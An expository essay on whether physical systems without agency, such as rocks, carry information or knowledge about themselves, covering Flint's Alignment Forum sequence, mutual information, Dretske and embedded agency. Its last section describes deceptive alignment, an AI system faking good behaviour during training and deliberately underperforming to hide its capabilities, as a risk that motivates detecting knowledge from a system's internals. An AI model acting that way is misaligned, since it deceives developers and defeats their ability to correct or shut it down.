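# Whether physical systems without agency have information about themselves, and what this means for embedded agents

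## The question and the ideas it needs

Information theory measures how much the state of one thing narrows down the state of another. It applies to any pair of physical objects. A tree's rings vary with the rainfall in the years it grew, so they carry information about rainfall, and this doesn't require the tree to remember anything. The theory also applies to an object paired with itself. A rock's state fully determines itself, so by this measure the rock has all the information about itself that there is to have. Yet few people would say that the rock knows anything. Philosophers, physicists and AI researchers disagree about what the rock lacks, and some doubt that it lacks anything. The answer matters for embedded agents, which are physical objects inside the world they try to understand.

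Flint (2021) poses a precise version of the question in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. If someone claims that knowledge is accumulating in a particular region of a closed physical system, what physical fact would make the claim true?

### Why the question starts from physics

Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, the essay that opens the sequence, gives three versions of the set-up. In one, the system is a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. In another, it is a snapshot of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule based on their neighbours' states, and the region is a patch of the grid. In the simplest, the system is a list of numbers that changes from one time step to the next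 under some rule, and the region is a subset of those numbers. The person testing the claim does not know how the region encodes its supposed knowledge, where any agent ends and its surroundings begin, or what mechanism does the computing.

Flint has a practical reason for not starting with agents. Large-scale search in machine learning can produce a system whose inner workings its builders barely understand. He imagines a robot vacuum cleaner that has unexpectedly built up detailed knowledge of the people in the house. Its owner would want to know this, but the machine might deceive anyone who questions it through its normal outputs, so the test has to examine its mechanism.

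He also has a theoretical reason. A ball rolling down a hill, a computer calculating the square root of two and a team of people building a house all reach a target state despite disturbances. He argues that only the builders do this by accumulating knowledge, and suggests that this may be the main difference between agents and other systems that settle into a target state. If so, defining knowledge in terms of agents is circular.

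Flint wants a definition of knowledge that gives necessary and sufficient conditions, and every entity that exerts goal-directed influence over the future must meet them. He requires this of every such entity because his working hypothesis is that knowledge of an environment is a prerequisite for power over it. A reader who doubts this hypothesis can drop that requirement and still pursue the question. The definition may build up the notions of "agent" and "computer" from physics but may not take them as basic. It doesn't have to provide a practical way to detect knowledge yet. Flint found counterexamples to each of the four definitions he tried.

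### Entropy and mutual information

The obvious candidate for the physical fact is correlation, and information theory supplies a unit for it. Suppose that an environment consists of two switches, each up or down, with all four combinations equally likely. Two yes-or-no questions (is the left switch up? is the right one?) identify the combination, and no cleverer scheme does better on average. The *entropy* of the environment is therefore two bits. For any variable X the formula is

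H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the state x and the sum runs over all the states. Here each of the four states contributes ¼ × 2 = ½, which makes 2. With less tidy probabilities the entropy is usually not a whole number, and one gets down to it only by asking about many cases together and taking the average per case.

Now add a region: a peg that a linkage moves up or down to match the left switch. Anyone who looks at the peg has one question left to ask about the switches instead of two. *Mutual information* is this saving,

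I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, for someone who knows Y. In the example it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. An equivalent formula, which *Relationship Between Entropy and Mutual Information* gives alongside the first, is I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), with H(X,Y) for the entropy of the pair taken together. The switches have an entropy of two bits and the peg has one. The pair still has only four possible states, since the left switch fixes the peg, so its entropy is two bits and the sum is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. The second formula also makes it plain that mutual information is symmetric. The switches hold exactly as much information about the peg as the peg holds about the switches, even though the linkage pushes in one direction only.

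Other linkages give other values:

| How the linkage sets the peg | Mutual information between peg and switches |
|---|---|
| It copies the left switch | 1 bit |
| It reverses the left switch | 1 bit |
| It raises the peg when the two switches agree | 1 bit |
| It copies the left switch correctly three times in four, at random | about 0.19 bits |
| It has rusted, and the peg stays up | 0 bits |

The top three rows show that an investigator can compute the measure without knowing the code, which is why it suits Flint's purpose. The third row is odd because its peg narrows four combinations to two, yet someone who looks at it learns nothing about either switch alone.

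What happens when the same variable stands in both places? Someone who knows X has nothing left to ask about X, so H(X|X) = 0 and

I(X;X) = H(X).

TU Berlin's *Mutual Information* lists this identity and the upper bound that I(X;Y) never exceeds the smaller of the two entropies, H(X) and H(Y). So nothing can hold more information about a rock than the rock itself does. In a phrase from Flint's sequence, the rock is "a perfect map of itself". But the identity holds for every variable, including the state of a brain or a hard disk, so it cannot by itself distinguish things that know themselves from things that do not. It is also disputed whether a thing's perfect match with itself counts as information "about" it.

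In Shannon's theory, *self-information* means the surprise of a single outcome, −log₂ p, which is one bit when a fair coin lands heads and ten bits for an event with a probability of 1 in 1,024. *CS3236 Lecture Notes #1* (Scarlett, 2022) introduces it as a measure of how surprised we are that an event occurred, regardless of the event's importance. Entropy is the average self-information over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Some writers call entropy itself self-information, because of the identity above. Neither usage implies that a system has information about itself, though the term can suggest it.

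### Why one snapshot is not enough

All of these quantities are properties of probability distributions, so a single snapshot of a system can't determine them. For example, a snapshot with the left switch up, the right switch down and the peg up fits both a peg that copies the left switch, where the mutual information is one bit, and the rusted peg, where it is zero. To tell the cases apart, an investigator has to run the system many times from different starting points and count how often each pair of states occurs. For the shipping container, that means repeatedly loading it with its contents in different places, letting it run, and tabulating the state of the region against the state of everything else.

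Even a very long table depends on what the investigator allowed to vary. Welding the left switch in the up position leaves the linkage intact, so the peg would still follow the switch if the switch could move. But the peg's mutual information with the environment falls to zero, because the peg no longer removes any uncertainty. Likewise, if only one state is possible for the rock, its entropy is zero, and so is its information about itself. So "the rock has complete information about itself" is shorthand for a statement about the rock and a range of other states it could have been in.

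In a comment on Flint's essay, Chloe Thompson proposed a measure that doesn't need the distribution, K(x) − K(x|r), where x is the state of the thing of interest and r is the state of the region. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given r as input. By this measure, a dot placed on a map at random counts as knowledge if it lands on the right spot. Thompson thought this was a good result, because one could then assess an inscribed rock from outer space without knowing where the inscription came from. She soon had doubts, because the measure includes the length of a decoding program but not its running time, and so misses much of what makes a record hard to use. She also found that the measure's average over a distribution is close to Shannon's mutual information, which does depend on a distribution.

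### Carrying information, having access to it, and knowing

Ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish between carrying information, having access to it, and knowing something. Suppose a film camera photographs a gate and nobody develops the film. The film *carries information* about the gate, because its chemistry would differ if the gate had been in another position. This is a claim about correlation, which mutual information measures. The camera does not *have access* to that information, because no process inside it reads the film or runs differently depending on what is on it. A guard who develops the film does have access, and if she sees that the gate was open, she *knows* that it was.

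Information theory was built for the first of these claims. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, first published in 1948, Shannon (1957) treats meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. It matters to him that the actual message is one of a set of possible messages and that the system can handle any of them.

Knowledge has a separate literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the traditional analysis, in which a person knows a proposition if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Neither this analysis nor any other has won wide acceptance. The traditional analysis also helps little with Flint's question, because it assumes a subject who has beliefs, and the investigator looking at the Game of Life grid is trying to find out whether there is one. Mutual information can come in fractions of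 a bit and describes a whole range of possible states, while the traditional analysis concerns one subject and one proposition. Flint's own use of "knowledge" falls somewhere between these two notions. In a reply under his essay, he reserves the word for what is both informative and ready to guide action, and admits that this may stretch its standard meaning.

### Agents inside the world

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* broadly defines an *agent* as a being with the capacity to act. On the standard account, action is intentional and caused by the agent's mental states and events. Broader accounts include beings that act without intentions, but a rock is not an agent on either kind of account.

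Theories of rational choice usually place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy, by contrast, is in the environment she is trying to change. She is an *embedded agent*, which the paper describes by four characteristics: it has no well-defined channels for input and output, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and its parts are like the parts of everything around it. These characteristics are connected. For example, Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts, and an environment much larger than she is may contain copies of her, which would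 make it unclear where her inputs and outputs are.

The rock matters to the theory of agency because agents are also made of non-agent parts, such as bits and atoms, as the Alignment Forum's *Embedded Agency* puts it. A physicist who has not marked Emmy's boundary in advance would see her as one more region of the container. Whatever makes it true that Emmy knows something about herself must therefore be a fact about that region that is not true of a rock.

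Flint poses his question in the third person. A *third-person description* privileges no location or viewpoint within the world it describes. Examples are the floor plan of a museum and the complete state of a Game of Life grid. A *first-person description* describes the world as it is available from one location or to one system, such as "the stairs are behind me, and the next room is out of sight." A visitor who has memorized the floor plan may still not know which room she is in. Emmy has to work from a first-person description towards a third-person one, while the investigator of the container starts with a third-person description and wants to find out whether a first-person one is available to anything inside.

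### Four positions

Writers disagree about what a region needs to have information or knowledge. On the correlation view, which the commenter duck_master defends under Flint's essay, mutual information is enough. On the usability view, which Flint leans toward, the system must also be able to use the information. On the function view, a state is about the thing that selection or design shaped it to reflect. On the observer view, which Chris Leong proposes in the same discussion, a collection of particles represents something only within a frame of interpretation.

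## The view that any correlated object has information

In a 2021 comment on the sequence, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, answered Flint's question by defining an object's knowledge of something as simply mutual information between the two. By this definition, a tree knows about past rainfall, and the peg in the linkage example knows about the left switch. Demski grants that the definition has obvious problems and offers it as a starting point. He recommends beginning with very simple notions that apply to everything and building up to the complicated kinds of knowledge that Flint is looking for.

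### Every object as a viewpoint

Demski reaches this definition by asking what third-person descriptions are for. He thinks people use them to translate between different observers' perspectives, so anyone writing one has to decide what counts as a possible observer. He would count every physical object, because a narrower rule might leave out someone who matters, and he is confident that this one doesn't.

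He calls the result "little baby panpsychism", after the doctrine that mind is present in all matter. He says an object "experiences" an event if the event's effects reach it, which again means that the two have mutual information. He isn't claiming that all physical objects have conscious experiences in any meaningful sense.

The commenter duck_master takes the same side under Flint's opening essay, and applies the view to one of Flint's own counterexamples. Photons that bounce off the Earth strike a rock in orbit and alter it slightly at the subatomic level, which gives the rock an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs. Flint thinks this plainly isn't knowledge. duck_master thinks it is, but that how much the rock knows depends on how one describes it. On this view, the rock knows about human affairs only when described as a quantum object, because someone who examined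 it at that level for long enough could recover them, along with how the rock formed and in what order it got its chips and scratches. Someone who could examine it only as an everyday object would learn roughly what chemicals it contains and where its largest fractures are, but nothing about people.

An everyday description of an object groups together a vast number of its microscopic states. Grouping states can never raise the object's mutual information with anything else, so the object has at least as much information under a microscopic description as under an everyday one. On this view, then, nobody can say how much information a rock has before settling which of its states count as different.

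The argument also involves an easily missed step from what an examiner would learn from the rock to what the rock knows. A scientist can learn about old droughts from a tree's rings because she already knows how trees grow. The tree has the rings but lacks that knowledge. Similarly, the rock in orbit contains the imprints but not the physics needed to decode them.

### What a signal carries

Mutual information is an amount, and an amount doesn't settle what the information is. One bit about the two switches could be the position of the left one, or it could be whether they agree. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, remarks that one can average how much information two messages carry, but that there is no average of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. Dretske, a philosopher, had set out in a book of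 1981 to define what a single signal carries. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k stands for whatever the receiver already knows about the source, which may be nothing. If a chess player already knows that her opponent's own pieces occupied all but two of the squares his knight could have moved to, then learning that it did not go to one of the two also gives her the information that it went to the other. Jaeger (2004) therefore states the definition relative to a given subject.

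A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes the probability of petrol exactly 1. Dretske gives three arguments against a lower threshold, such as 0.9. First, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red and the information that it is heavy without carrying the information that it is both, because each could be 0.91 probable while the combination is less than 0.9 probable. Second, information could be lost along a chain even though every link passed it on. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A only about 0.83 probable. Third, a lower threshold would break the connection between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball blind from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls doesn't know that it is red, although the probability is 0.94.

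Dretske's view is therefore narrower than Demski's. The peg that copies the left switch three times out of four has some mutual information with the switches, but by Dretske's rule it doesn't carry the information that any particular fact about them is true, because every combination remains possible. Dretske also requires the correlation to be lawful. A thermometer carries the information that its own room is at 72°F, but not that the room next door is, even if it happens to be, because the reading would have been the same had that room been colder. A dot that lands on the right spot of a map by luck also carries no information, though Thompson's measure counts it as knowledge.

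In *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, Suppes rejects the requirement of probability 1, though he doesn't think the mistake is fatal to the general plan. Dretske considers the worry that no real instrument meets this requirement. He answers that nobody accounts for every conceivable mishap when computing these probabilities. An engineer who calls a voltmeter reliable, for example, assumes that its spring won't start behaving like putty. Dretske calls such background assumptions "channel conditions" and admits that choosing them is partly arbitrary or pragmatic.

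When those conditions are met, he regards information as objective. It is on the printed page or the magnetic disk whether or not anyone can extract it, and it existed before there were minds. His reason for this is probably the best argument for the whole view. If information were something that minds assign to meaningless events, as many cognitive scientists treat it, it could not be used to explain how some physical systems come to have minds, because the explanation would already assume a mind. Flint refuses to define knowledge in terms of agents for the same reason.

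### Knowledge ascribed from outside

Computer scientists reached a similar definition while working on an engineering problem. In the 1980s they usually said a machine knew a fact if it stored a sentence stating the fact or could derive one from other stored sentences. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts this with the *situated automata* approach, which ascribes knowledge to a machine based on how its states correlate with the state of its surroundings. *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) shows that a machine can have knowledge in this sense, with all the usual logical properties, without storing such sentences.

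*Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a 1994 web page about their work, gives an example. The programmer specifies that it is raining whenever bit 1 is on, that rain makes the ground wet, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. She asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. A compiler turns this into a simple circuit, which contains no sentences about rain or anything else.

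Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, give the definition in general form, and Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, develop it at book length. A complete state of the world lists the state of every component and the state of the environment. Then:

A component in state s knows p if and only if p is true in every possible world in which the component is in state s.

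The possible worlds are the complete states that can occur, and the person analysing the system decides which states those are. The definition is close to Dretske's, but it replaces "probability 1 given the signal" with "true in every world where the signal occurs". *The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) translates Dretske's theory in this way into modal logic, the logic of what holds across possible worlds.

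Take a thermostat whose contact is either closed, which turns the heating on, or open. The room is cold or warm and its window is open or shut, which makes four conditions. The contact closes whenever the room is cold. With the contact closed, two of the four conditions remain possible, and the thermostat knows whatever is true in both:

| Statement | Cold room, window open | Cold room, window shut | Does the thermostat know it? |
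|---|---|---|---|
| The room is cold | true | true | yes |
| The window is open | true | false | no |
| The room is cold or the window is open | true | true | yes |
| The contact is closed | true | true | yes |
| 17 is a prime number | true | true | yes |

If the four conditions are equally likely, the thermostat has one bit of mutual information with the room, and the table shows what that information is. But what information the thermostat has depends on the list of possible worlds as much as on the wiring. Suppose that in winter an open window always makes the room cold. The analyst then removes the world with a warm room and an open window from the list. Now, when its contact is open, the thermostat has the information that the window is shut, even though its wiring hasn't changed.

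Or suppose that the contact sticks closed one time in a million when the room is warm. If the list includes that possibility, a thermostat with a closed contact no longer knows that the room is cold, even though its mutual information with the room has fallen by only about a hundred-thousandth of a bit. An engineer would normally leave it off the list, just as Dretske ignores the chance that the voltmeter's spring turns to putty.

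Fagin and colleagues concede that it may seem strange to say that wires know facts, but they find it useful to do so. In one of their examples, a sender keeps sending a single bit, over a line that may lose messages, until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver sends acknowledgements continually once it has the bit. When one arrives, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit, and can safely stop. If it stopped earlier, the receiver might never get the bit. The receiver never knows that an acknowledgement got through, because silence could also mean that the line is losing the sender's messages. A designer can use this reasoning to design a correct protocol without supposing that either device thinks.

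The devices don't have to compute what they know in this sense. Fagin and colleagues describe this knowledge as an external notion, which someone reasoning about the system ascribes to its parts. They don't assume that the parts can answer questions based on it.

### What the rock knows

If we replace the thermostat with a rock, this view implies that the rock knows its own state, including its mass and the position of every crack, because it has those properties in every world in which it is in its present state. It also knows every necessary truth, because necessary truths hold in all worlds. Its introspection is perfect too, which no person's is. What a component knows depends only on its state, so if the rock knows p, it knows p in every world in which it is in that state, and therefore it knows that it knows p. By the same reasoning, if the rock doesn't know whether it is raining in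 Paris, it knows that it doesn't know.

The rock has less information under Dretske's definition, because his second condition excludes necessary truths, which have a probability of 1 before any signal arrives. The rock's present state does carry the information that the rock is in that state, as long as it could have been in a different one, though all of Dretske's examples concern signals from a separate source.

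The possible-worlds result seems less impressive given that it depends on the analyst's choice to treat the rock as an agent. Fagin and colleagues divide a system into agents and an environment, and they define no knowledge for the environment because they aren't usually interested in what it knows. The division depends on the analysis, and they note that a message buffer can go on either side. A rock would normally count as part of the environment and know nothing, but an analyst can give it perfect self-knowledge by moving it to the list of agents.

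They also assume that an agent's state consists of all the information the agent has access to. This is a reasonable simplification for a computer process and its memory. But if the analyst defines a rock's state as the position of every atom in it, the assumption implies that the rock has access to all those positions. This presupposes an answer to the original question of whether a rock has access to any information.

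### Knowing too much and never being wrong

If p is true in every world in which a component is in its present state, and p logically implies q, then q is true in all those worlds too. So on this view the component knows every logical consequence of what it knows, a property called *logical omniscience*, which people don't have. Suppose a memory chip stores the product of two very large prime numbers. The product has the same prime factors in every world, so the chip knows the factors. Yet calculating them from the product may take longer than anyone can wait, and some widely used ciphers rely on that difficulty.

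Fagin and colleagues can reply that they never claimed the chip could produce the factors. That is a fair answer for a designer's purposes, and they accept that the external notion is wrong for some applications. Dretske faces a milder version of the problem. By his definition, anything that carries the information that a figure is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. But he requires more for knowledge than receiving information, so someone can receive all of this information without knowing all of it.

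In reply, duck_master gives a separate account of abstract facts, on which an agent knows such a fact if it would answer a suitable question correctly or bet heavily on the right answer. For example, duck_master did not know that 384,384 × 20,201 is 7,764,941,184 before using a calculator. duck_master guesses that a rock knows the answer to a deep mathematical question only if a proof is inscribed on it, but calls this guess unprincipled. The separate account is a considerable retreat, because a rock can't answer questions, and critics of the correlation view want roughly that kind of condition for knowledge of ordinary facts as well.

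By this definition, nothing a component knows can be false, because the actual world is always one of the worlds in which the component is in its present state. This seems right for knowledge and information. Dretske says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But a theory of minds also has to explain mistakes. When the thermostat's contact sticks in a warm room, we would like to say that the thermostat misrepresents the room as cold, but by the definition the closed contact never carried the information that the room was cold. Mutual information doesn't help, since the peg that reverses the left switch has a full bit of mutual information with the switch and isn't mistaken about anything.

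Both theories can account for error by adding a standard of correctness from outside the correlation. Fagin and colleagues obtain a notion of belief by having the analyst change which worlds count as possible for the agent. If the analyst counts only worlds in which the contact works, a stuck thermostat falsely believes that the room is cold. For Dretske, learning sets the standard by giving a brain structure its role. When a child who has learned to recognize birds calls an airplane a bird, the child activates a structure that developed to carry the information that something is a bird, and the structure fails to perform that role.

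Another objection is that, on this view, almost everything knows about almost everything. In the comments on Flint's essay, TAG asked duck_master how knowledge could ever be absent if it is just mutual information. duck_master replied that knowledge as a whole can't be absent, but knowledge of a particular fact can be, when the object has no relationship with that fact. TAG asked whether this meant rocks have non-zero knowledge, and the exchange ends there.

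duck_master's answer is better than it looks. An object can have plenty of mutual information with its surroundings as a whole but none with any single fact about them, as with the peg that rises when the two switches agree. The photons reaching an orbiting rock carry overlapping traces of people, clouds, oceans and much else, so they may reveal very little about any one event. By the stricter definitions, the rock knows even less about the outside world, because it doesn't know a fact if even one alternative history in which that fact is false would have left the rock in the same state. It still knows its own state, because no alternative history could leave it in the same state and also make that state different.

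### A base for richer notions

Demski's main defence is that mutual information is only the bottom layer. The next layer is tacit knowledge, or know-how, which he defines as an object's ability to take part successfully in patterns. On this definition, a screw "knows how" to fit a threaded hole of the right size, and to go further in when someone turns it one way. An object learns, relative to some goal, if experience tends to widen the range of situations in which it meets that goal. Mutual information that an event leaves in the object is accessible relative to that goal if it makes the object better at pursuing it. An event near a sleeping person may slightly rearrange her cells without her ever noticing. She then has mutual information with the event, but none of it is accessible relative to any goal that matters to her learning.

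Dretske also distinguishes carrying information from knowing. He defines perceptual knowledge as belief caused by information, so voltmeters and radios, which carry information, would also need beliefs to know anything. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. If that pattern makes someone believe that the friend has arrived, the information has caused her belief, and she knows he is there. If she would have believed it on hearing any knock, she doesn't know, even though she is right. Similarly, the knocks may frighten a fly off the door, but the information doesn't cause this, because any loud knocking would do the same.

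As far as the rock is concerned, the defence largely amounts to conceding the point at issue. Flint already held that mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. Demski puts the rock's information about human affairs in the bottom layer and treats it as inaccessible, so the two agree on what the rock has and roughly on what it lacks. Whether the bottom layer counts as "knowing" is then a matter of terminology, and Dretske starts from much the same layer without using the word. Calling it knowledge also doesn't help the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner, since by that standard her chairs know about the household too. Even duck_master, in reply to Flint, went on to require a "sufficiently simple" representation of a fact, and a simpler one still for knowledge that an agent can act on.

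Whether the upper layers can be built out of the lower ones is still disputed. Flint liked the idea of defining knowledge by how well a thing fits its environment, because it might avoid the need to define goals. But he pointed out that Demski's notion of accessible information depends on goals, and asked how Demski would define them. Suppose a pebble in a river gets rounder with every collision and so rolls more easily. Its shape also comes to have mutual information with the stones it has struck. If we take "rolls downstream" as its goal, then on a literal reading of Demski's account, the pebble has learned to roll from accessible information about the riverbed. Demski admits that his account of learning is mathematically vague, and a more precise version would need some way to rule out goals that an observer picked to suit the object. If that requires a prior notion of an agent, the construction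 is circular in the way Flint wanted to avoid. In later work on teleosemantics, Demski tries to fill this gap by considering what a state was optimized to reflect.

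## The view that information must be usable to count as knowledge

Flint and Demski agree that photons from the Earth leave traces in an orbiting rock, and that the rock can't use these traces. On the usability view, this is why the rock doesn't know about human affairs. The view is easier to state for people, who act on what they know, than for a region of a sealed container in which nobody has yet identified any people or actions. Flint tried four definitions of the accumulation of knowledge and turned to usefulness only as the simpler ones failed.

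### Resemblance and correlation

Flint began with the idea that knowledge accumulates in a region when the region comes to resemble the whole system more closely. Suppose the investigator opens the container and finds a sheet of paper with marks that match the positions of the crates, and the match improves from hour to hour. It is then natural to say that something in the container is learning where the crates are. The investigator can check the match with statistics. Flint suggests comparing the brightness of points on a map with the brightness of the ground, or the positions of figurines in a military planning room with the coordinates of cities.

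A computer is a counterexample to this definition because it can store the same map as zeros and ones. The charges in its memory cells depend on where the crates are, but they don't look like a floor plan. An investigator who sees the system at a single moment and doesn't know the code can't find the connection.

Flint's second definition is mutual information, which doesn't require the investigator to know how the information is encoded. He imagines a computer in the container that uses a camera to search for an object and stores the object's location. Over many runs with the object in different places, the final state of the memory varies with the object's position, so the mutual information between the two has risen by the end of the search.

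But the photons that enter the camera also strike the computer's case. Each one may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, and over time these changes gain high mutual information with the object's position. By this definition, the case could know as much about the object as the computer does. Flint concluded that mutual information leaves out whether information is useful and accessible. He found that it also fails for self-knowledge, since a computer's mutual information with itself doesn't grow when the computer studies its own circuits.

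### How much information the computer's case has

One commenter expected the marks on the case to drop out of the calculation if the investigator measured less finely, but the stored location to remain, because a memory cell keeps its value when a few electrons are out of place. Another commenter similarly argued that a rock on the moon would have picked up different traces of human history if it had started out a couple of atoms to the left, while a ship moved by the same distance would produce the same chart. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle how finely to measure, and the same commenter noted that someone can know the position of a single atom.

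A further reply was that the marks may have no information about the object in the first place, because so much else affects the light. The commenter compared them to a *one-time pad*, a cipher that combines each bit of a message with a random key bit. Let A be the message bit, B the key bit and C = A XOR B, which is 0 when A and B match and 1 when they differ. A and B are independent and fair, so these four cases are equally likely:

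| Message A | Key B | Cipher C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an eavesdropper sees that C is 1. Two cases remain, with A = 0 in one and A = 1 in the other, so she is as uncertain about the message as before:

I(C;A) = H(A) − H(A|C) = 1 − 1 = 0.

If she also has the key, only one case remains. The cipher bit then saves her a whole question:

I(C;A|B) = H(A|B) − H(A|B,C) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

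The peg that rises when two switches agree works the same way, with one switch as the message and the other as the key.

In the container, A is the object's position, B is everything else that affects the light, and C is a mark on the case. If B varies unpredictably, the mark reveals little about the object. An observer who knew B could read the mark as a record, as people do with photographic film. A camera helps control B by letting light reach each point of the film from only one direction.

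This reply weakens Flint's example but doesn't refute it. A one-time pad hides the message completely only because its key is perfectly random. If B were 1 just a quarter of the time, C would match A three times in four, and I(C;A) would be about 0.19 bits, as with the unreliable peg. The case also has an enormous number of marks. With 25 such marks and independent errors, the majority would match A more than 99 times in 100. Flint's definition also concerns the environment as a whole, which includes B, and C has a full bit of information about the pair A and B even with a perfectly random key.

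### Recording and modelling

In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint looks for a principled way to choose how finely to measure a system. He sorts its detailed physical configurations into groups, so that knowing the system's current group is enough to predict its next one. He calls this grouping a *digital abstraction layer*. Electrons can be arranged in a memory cell in countless ways, but someone who knows only whether each cell is "high" or "low" can predict the computer's next step. Similarly, each position in a strand of DNA holds one of four molecules, which amounts to two bits regardless of exactly where the atoms are.

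Most groupings lack this property. In one large Game of Life construction, blocks of thousands of cells behave like single cells of a bigger Game of Life. Grouping the configurations by the pattern of the big cells makes the next pattern predictable from the current one, but if we group them by whether each row has an odd or even number of live cells, we can't predict the next group from the current one.

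Flint's third definition is the mutual information between the high-level states in a region and the detailed state of the whole system. It covers computer memory, genomes and the connections between brain cells. Flint meant it to exclude the marks on the computer's case, but it may not. If a photon breaks a chemical bond in the plastic and the bond stays broken, the pattern of broken bonds now predicts the pattern later, which is enough for a digital abstraction layer if the definition is read literally. Flint also agreed with a commenter who found another flaw. The high-level state is part of the whole system, so its mutual information with the whole is just its own entropy.

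His own counterexample is a data recorder. Suppose two robot vacuum cleaners watch the same household for a month. One stores all its video. The other works out when people leave, what upsets them and whom they trust, and then deletes its video. The recorder has at least as much mutual information with the household as the modeller. By a theorem called the *data processing inequality*, no computation on the video can raise that amount:

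I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function t.

Flint accepts that the recorder has some knowledge. He objects to the implication that replacing video with a model derived from it never adds knowledge and usually loses some. He would be mildly concerned to find that his vacuum cleaner kept recordings, and much more concerned to find that it had built a sophisticated model of human psychology from them.

Simplicity doesn't explain what makes knowledge usable either. When duck_master proposed that we can act on knowledge if it is in a simple enough form, Flint gave the example of a piece of wood on which someone has carved the moon's position night after night. The carvings are very simple, but they are less useful for guiding action than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics, even if the textbook is a complicated computer file.

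### The go-kart test

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, turns from measuring correlation to examining how a system performs. He starts with a computer that must send a message to a satellite and has only enough power for one attempt. At first the computer is about equally likely to succeed wherever the satellite is. As observations come in, it settles on one position, and just before it transmits, it would fail badly if the satellite were anywhere else. Knowledge here makes the computer more dependent on the world being a particular way, although people usually think that knowledge makes them more flexible.

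The same is true of knowledge that helps in many situations. Flint imagines someone from a community without technology who learns to use a search engine. This person now copes far better with modern life, but would cope worse than before in a world where search engines gave false answers. There are many more ways for a search engine to be wrong than to be right, but relying on one does the person no harm because the actual search engine is accurate.

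To test for this dependence, an investigator lets a system run in one environment, then moves it to a similar one. She compares how it performs there with how it would have performed if it had been there from the start, and repeats the comparison with many other environments. The more consistently the moved system does worse, the more knowledge it had accumulated about the first environment before the move.

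Flint applies the test to go-karts. A planning kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of the coming turn, and steers accordingly. As it enters a right turn, the investigator freezes the world and replaces the turn with a left one. The kart has partly committed itself to going right, and needs a few observations to discover the change, so it takes the left turn worse than if it had approached it normally. A simpler kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, corrects a little, and carries on. It does exactly the same in the replaced turn as in an ordinary one. Here are some invented times for the left turn:

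| Kart | Approaching normally | After the switch | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans from camera images | 8 seconds | 12 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Drives straight until it hits a wall | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | none |
| Drives straight until it hits a wall, and records all sensor data | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | none |

The recording kart has more mutual information with the course than the planning kart does. But nothing it does depends on its recordings, so it loses nothing when the turn changes, and by this test it has no knowledge. The planning kart counts as having knowledge because its steering depends on what it has worked out about this turn. The planning kart is faster both before and after the switch, but a slow kart can lose nothing because the test measures how much a system loses by being moved.

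The result depends heavily on which environments the investigator tries. If the planning kart has also learned how its tyres grip, it will have learned this on every course with the same surface, so moving it between those courses won't reveal that knowledge. She would have to include an icy course to find it, much as Flint has to include worlds with search engines that give false answers. The test also detects commitment rather than truth. A kart that has mistaken a gentle bend for a hairpin has committed itself, and so has a heavy kart without a computer that is already swinging to the right. An investigator would need another way to tell whether a system's commitment comes from what it has learned or from its momentum.

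### The chart on the sunken ship

Flint rejects the definition for a different reason. In one example, the crew of a ship sailing along a coast draws an accurate chart, but the ship sinks before anyone uses it. By the go-kart test, there was no knowledge on board, because no action depended on the chart. Yet a visitor to the ship could have watched the crew draw an accurate chart.

A commenter called Pattern didn't find this troubling, because people who acquire information and then die may well lose knowledge. Flint agreed that the knowledge was lost, but pointed out that under the definition the ship never had any to lose. He added that the ship could be sailing into an unforeseen storm that was certain to destroy it. The chart would then have no chance of being used, but he would still say the ship was accumulating knowledge.

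He cares about this case because he wants a definition that helps people detect dangerous knowledge before a system acts on it. If a robot vacuum cleaner is building a model of human psychology, its owner already has reason to worry. His main concern is *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system comes to understand its own training and then behaves well so that its developers will release it. Such a system has to learn about its training before it can deceive anyone, so a test based only on its actions could come too late.

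Such a system may lie about what it knows, or even lose bets on purpose to seem less capable, so Flint wants to examine its internals and count the information he finds there as knowledge, whether or not the system has used it. Developers could then shut down a system that was learning more than they expected, or limit what it could learn. Flint concedes that a definition built for this purpose may be of little use elsewhere, and that reading knowledge from internals may be impossible.

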